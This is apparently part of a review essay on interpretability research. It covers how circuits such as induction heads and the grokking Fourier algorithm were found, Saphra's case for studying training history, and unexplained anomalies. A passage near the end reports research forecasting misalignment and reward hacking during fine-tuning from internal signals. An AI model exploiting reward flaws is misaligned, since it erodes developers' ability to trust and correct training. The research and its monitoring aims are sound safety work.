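Most of these investigations started with a behaviour that researchers could measure with a single number, but the work on nested brackets did not. Wang and colleagues noticed that the complexity curves of different heads were diverging, and they had not decided in advance to study brackets. Barez and colleagues point out that this approach, unlike scoring heads for induction, doesn't require researchers to specify the type of head they are looking for. Wang and colleagues still needed a number to confirm the circuit, and they used the loss on nested brackets. A number therefore seems more important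 for checking a mechanism than for finding one.

Researchers have also found circuits without comparing a network before and after a sudden change. By studying only the finished model, a team led by Kevin Wang traced how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences with two names. A sudden change also does not always lead researchers to a circuit. When Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, the loss had several small bumps, which corresponded to the network learning different digits of the answer. Although the network was small and they could tell what it had learned at each bump, they published only the loss curves, not a circuit.

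The search may also fail because no single part of the network changed suddenly. Barez and colleagues warn that many heads can develop gradually and still produce a sharp change together. They consider an abrupt change better evidence of a distinct mechanism if the ability also emerges as models get larger and if different random seeds lead to separate groups of solutions. A short window of training can still narrow the list of candidates, as it did when Baherwani and colleagues compared two checkpoints of a Pythia model to find the heads behind a new ability.

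**A small model.** Size limits how completely researchers can explain a mechanism more than whether they can find part of one. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices in models with billions of parameters but could not establish exactly how the models combine them. Part of the difficulty is cost. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters $N$, while the cost of testing each head grows in proportion to $N$. Removing every head in turn therefore costs

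$$N^{0.33} \times N = N^{1.33}$$

up to a constant. Between their smallest and largest full-scale models, with 13 million and 13 billion parameters, the cost rises by a factor of about 10,000 for every checkpoint.

Having mathematics that fit the problem made the clearest difference in the work on grokking. Power and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had similar small networks and had plotted numbers in a ring, but they did not find the algorithm. Nanda found it by combining the matrix methods from the work on induction heads with a description of the weights as waves. He says in the acknowledgements that the investigation would never have happened without the mentorship he received at Anthropic, above all from Chris Olah.

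The same mathematics would have been less useful on some other networks that solve the same task. When Nanda and colleagues used dropout instead of weight decay, networks still generalised late, but their embeddings were not concentrated in a few frequencies. On a scale where 0 means that all frequencies are equally strong and values near 1 mean that a few dominate, these embeddings scored between 0.19 and 0.26, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for one-layer networks with weight decay and a modulus of 113. With the lightest dropout, waves explained only 71 to 74% of the variation in the logits, even when the analysis used eight or nine frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed more training and that dropout forces a network to store information redundantly. If Lieberum had trained his first network this way, he might not have noticed that its weights were periodic.

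A mechanism is easier to find when it dominates the task. *Discovering Complexity* (1993), by William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, describes two strategies for finding mechanisms. Researchers divide an activity into simpler operations (decomposition) and assign each operation to a part of the system (localization). Both strategies assume that the parts work fairly independently, so they can mislead when many parts share an operation or depend heavily on one another. They suit a network that adds modulo 113 well because, as Nanda and colleagues put it, a single circuit solves the task.

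A mechanism may dominate a task without being easy to assign to particular parts of a network. When Chen and colleagues suppressed BERT's grammar heads, the model kept most of its grammatical ability. Localization can also fail in a tiny network. In one with eight second-layer heads that all learned induction, removing any one of the weaker heads had almost no effect, although together they could replace the strongest.

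Researchers needed to be able to **alter a circuit's formation** to explain what that formation had caused. They didn't need this to find either of the main circuits, since they read both from finished weights. Olsson and colleagues altered formation using smeared keys. Barez and colleagues describe a general version of the experiment, in which researchers start several training runs from the same checkpoint and change one thing in each. Nobody has run such an experiment on the nested-bracket circuit, so the evidence that its formation changed the model's behaviour comes from ablations at successive checkpoints.

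**Quick reruns and shared code.** Quick reruns mattered more for follow-up work than for the original discoveries. Olsson and colleagues trained each of their models once and made their case without reruns, although Ootani's experiments show how misleading single runs can be. Nanda and colleagues published a notebook that reproduces their results and lets anyone download their checkpoints, and a new run takes minutes. Other teams trained hundreds of networks on modular addition and related tasks, and within three years they had found the pizza algorithm and worked through the dispute over matrices and cosets. Outside researchers could check the claims about Anthropic's large models only on other models, as Lieberum did with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

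These comparisons can't show how much each condition matters on its own, because the conditions tend to occur together. Small networks trained on artificial tasks take little compute to retrain and usually rely on few mechanisms, and their tasks often have solutions that mathematicians already know. The two main successes also aren't independent. Nanda worked on both, Lieberum contributed to the second after checking the first one's findings in public models, and the second used methods from the first. The two successes are therefore stronger evidence that this approach can work than that it often does.

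### Should researchers start with a network's history?

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, argued in The Gradient in 2023 that researchers pay too little attention to training. *Interpretability Creationism* compares explaining a finished network without studying its training to explaining an animal's behaviour without considering its evolution. For example, a cuckoo exploits other birds by leaving them to raise its chick. Europeans thought for centuries that these birds were generous hosts, and recognised the exploitation only after considering how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved.

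She argues that a finished network can mislead in similar ways. A structure may be a leftover that the network no longer uses, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never had a function. It may exist only because something else developed earlier, or it may have displaced a competing structure. Later work has found examples close to several of these. Some induction heads, for example, turned into function vector heads. In small networks, learning from context first competed with memorising, then gave way to a hybrid of the two.

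Saphra gives a stronger example in Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). Networks that classify images often contain neurons that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training, performance improved, so finding them in a trained network does not show that the network needs them.

She also questions whether experiments on a finished network are enough. Switching off a neuron may damage a model's French, but this could be because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the model rather than because it has a specific role in French. An intervention can also give the network internal signals unlike any it met in training, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. If a structure is responsible for an ability, Saphra says, one would expect the two to arise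 together.

In one case from her own research, the end of training alone could not have answered the main question. She and her coauthors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds, and the finished models fell into clusters that generalised differently. Training might have trapped some models in a worse solution, or those models might have been slower and would eventually have joined the better cluster. Intermediate checkpoints supported the first explanation. Although some models did move to the better cluster, those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued.

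Researchers also have good reason to start with mechanisms, because they need to know what to measure before they can follow a structure through training. Restricted loss revealed the Fourier circuit growing during the delay, but it made sense only after Nanda had worked out the algorithm. Yin and Steinhardt could see induction heads change roles because they already had a definition of an induction head. Barez and colleagues warn that a network may represent the same feature in different directions at different checkpoints, so a tool that detects the feature at one checkpoint can miss it at another.

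Behaviour alone is also consistent with too many mechanisms. Millière and Buckner give the example of tests that ask what someone with a false belief will do. One researcher found that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds. Another found that language models did much worse after small changes to the questions that left the required inference the same. The original score was not enough to tell whether GPT-3 was reasoning about beliefs or relying on patterns from similar texts. The same problem arises in modular addition, where a clock network and a pizza network can both answer every question correctly.

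Neuroscientists have had a similar debate. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) objects to the belief that experiments on neurons are the main route to understanding the brain. It argues that carefully breaking behaviour down into its components is equally important and should usually come first.

This works better for neural networks when their behaviour reveals more, and mistakes are often the most informative part. After the induction bump, the model made a new mistake at "Mrs Potter", which suggested that it was copying. The three-task network's accuracy on its middle plateau helped researchers identify the circuit behind it. But a network that adds every pair correctly makes no mistakes to analyse. Researchers could still have used its confidence on different pairs to distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, though they would have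 needed both in mind to know what to look for.

Saphra and the people who begin with finished networks disagree less than the title of her essay suggests. She accepts that causal claims require interventions and that researchers can establish some simple facts, such as which inputs activate a neuron, without looking at training. She advises repeating an analysis at several checkpoints, which takes little extra work when the checkpoints exist. She told Quanta Magazine that most interpretability research asks how a model works, while she asks why it works that way. The record suggests that it is usually easier to work out the how before the why. For both main circuits, researchers had identified the mechanism before they used the training history to find out when it formed and what it contributed.

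Evidence from training history can also conflict. Saphra recommends comparing many training runs, because a structure and an ability that vary together across random seeds are probably linked. She also cites the grammar heads in BERT, which she studied with Chen and colleagues, as a case where the structure appeared just before the ability. But comparing BERT runs across seeds showed no such link, so the best evidence came from suppressing the heads during training.

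### Leads that went nowhere

The published cases give a flattering picture of how often a sudden change leads to a mechanism. Olsson and colleagues mention in their credits that Catherine Olsson carried out many rounds of experiments that did not make it into the paper. They do say they want researchers to report indirect evidence even when it is inconclusive, and they include a list of things they could not explain. Besides the puzzles about in-context learning scores and single heads that resisted explanation, the list includes:

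- The training loss of a six-layer model with MLPs suddenly spiked, and they did not know why.
- In a four-layer model with MLPs, removing heads had much less concentrated effects than in any other model.
- Before the phase change, loss fell more slowly in small models than in large ones, but afterwards it fell faster in the small ones. The order reversed at about the time of the change.
- Some heads in models with more than 16 layers attended where an induction head would, but lowered the probability of the token they found there.

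The loss spike is the most useful example because it was as abrupt as the induction bump and easy to see, but it didn't lead to a mechanism. The heads that lower probabilities may turn out to be a better lead. Şahin and colleagues found similar heads in a model whose training discouraged copying, which suggests that such heads may help a model avoid repeating itself.

Nanda and colleagues also saw slingshots, abrupt events in which training briefly becomes unstable. Many of their one-layer networks generalised late without any slingshots, which is evidence against other researchers' proposal that slingshots explain grokking. They could also cause slingshots in a one-layer network by calculating the loss less precisely, which rounded many of the learning signals to zero. A sudden change of this kind may come from the arithmetic of training, and looking for a new circuit behind it would probably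 waste time.

Nobody can say what share of sudden changes reveal a mechanism without knowing how many of them researchers have investigated. Unpublished failures also make it harder to judge the conditions in the table. Small networks appear in most of the successes, but most researchers in this area study small networks, so small networks may be just as common among the failures. The evidence that suitable mathematics matters is better than the evidence for most of the other conditions, because it comes from cases where researchers had similar networks but different tools.

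### Explaining a change after it has happened

According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that changes inside a network predict changes in its behaviour is retrospective. Researchers usually study the finished network, work out which internal quantity matters, and then calculate it for earlier checkpoints. Because they already know when the behaviour changed, they can choose a quantity that moved beforehand. Forecasting is a harder test, since many quantities move during training and most of them may not predict any change in behaviour.

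Restricted and excluded loss are typical, because they depend on the frequencies of the finished network. A footnote in Nanda and colleagues' paper describes an alternative, which is to calculate the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the highest value. This gave similar curves without requiring researchers to know which frequencies the network will end up using, so it could serve as a warning during training. But it works only for a task whose algorithm researchers have already discovered, and they would still have to decide how high the value must be before they expect the behaviour to change.

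Barez and colleagues do describe some real forecasts, made with methods that don't require understanding the mechanism. Researchers have tried to predict which passages a large model will memorise, using smaller models or early checkpoints of the same model. Others have predicted when an ability will emerge by fine-tuning small models on the task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could tell whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

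Forecasts based on internal signals exist mainly for fine-tuning. Features linked to a model's persona can predict whether it will become broadly misaligned. Another group predicted when a model would start to exploit flaws in its reward, using measures such as how uncertain the reward model was and how far the trained model had drifted. Given one case that led to this behaviour and one that did not, their predictor would rank them correctly about 82% of the time. This is well above chance, but if the behaviour were rare, a developer who acted on every warning would face many false alarms.

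To use such signals for safety, developers would have to set an acceptable range for a quantity, monitor it during training, intervene if it leaves that range, and check that the problem does not return. Barez and colleagues found no published system that does all of this at scale. They also caution that nobody has shown the quantitative results on grokking carry over to the pretraining of large language models, which differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes through the data.

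Lack of access is the most immediate obstacle to studying the largest models. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies seldom let outsiders examine the internals of their models and release intermediate checkpoints even more rarely, and that researchers hardly ever get to compare more than one training run of a large model. Researchers need checkpoints to tell when a change happened, and a second run to tell whether its timing was an accident. Repeating the training with one thing changed is also expensive. Barez and colleagues' notable example of a controlled change to pretraining data at a realistic scale involved three models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens.

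Access would not solve every problem. Olsson and colleagues worked at the company that had trained their large models, but they still had few checkpoints and no ablations of those models. Nanda and colleagues add that larger models use more and larger circuits to solve harder tasks. Their own analysis took a lot of manual work, and their measures apply only to small networks doing one kind of arithmetic. They concluded that researchers would need automated methods and task-independent measures to do the same in larger models.
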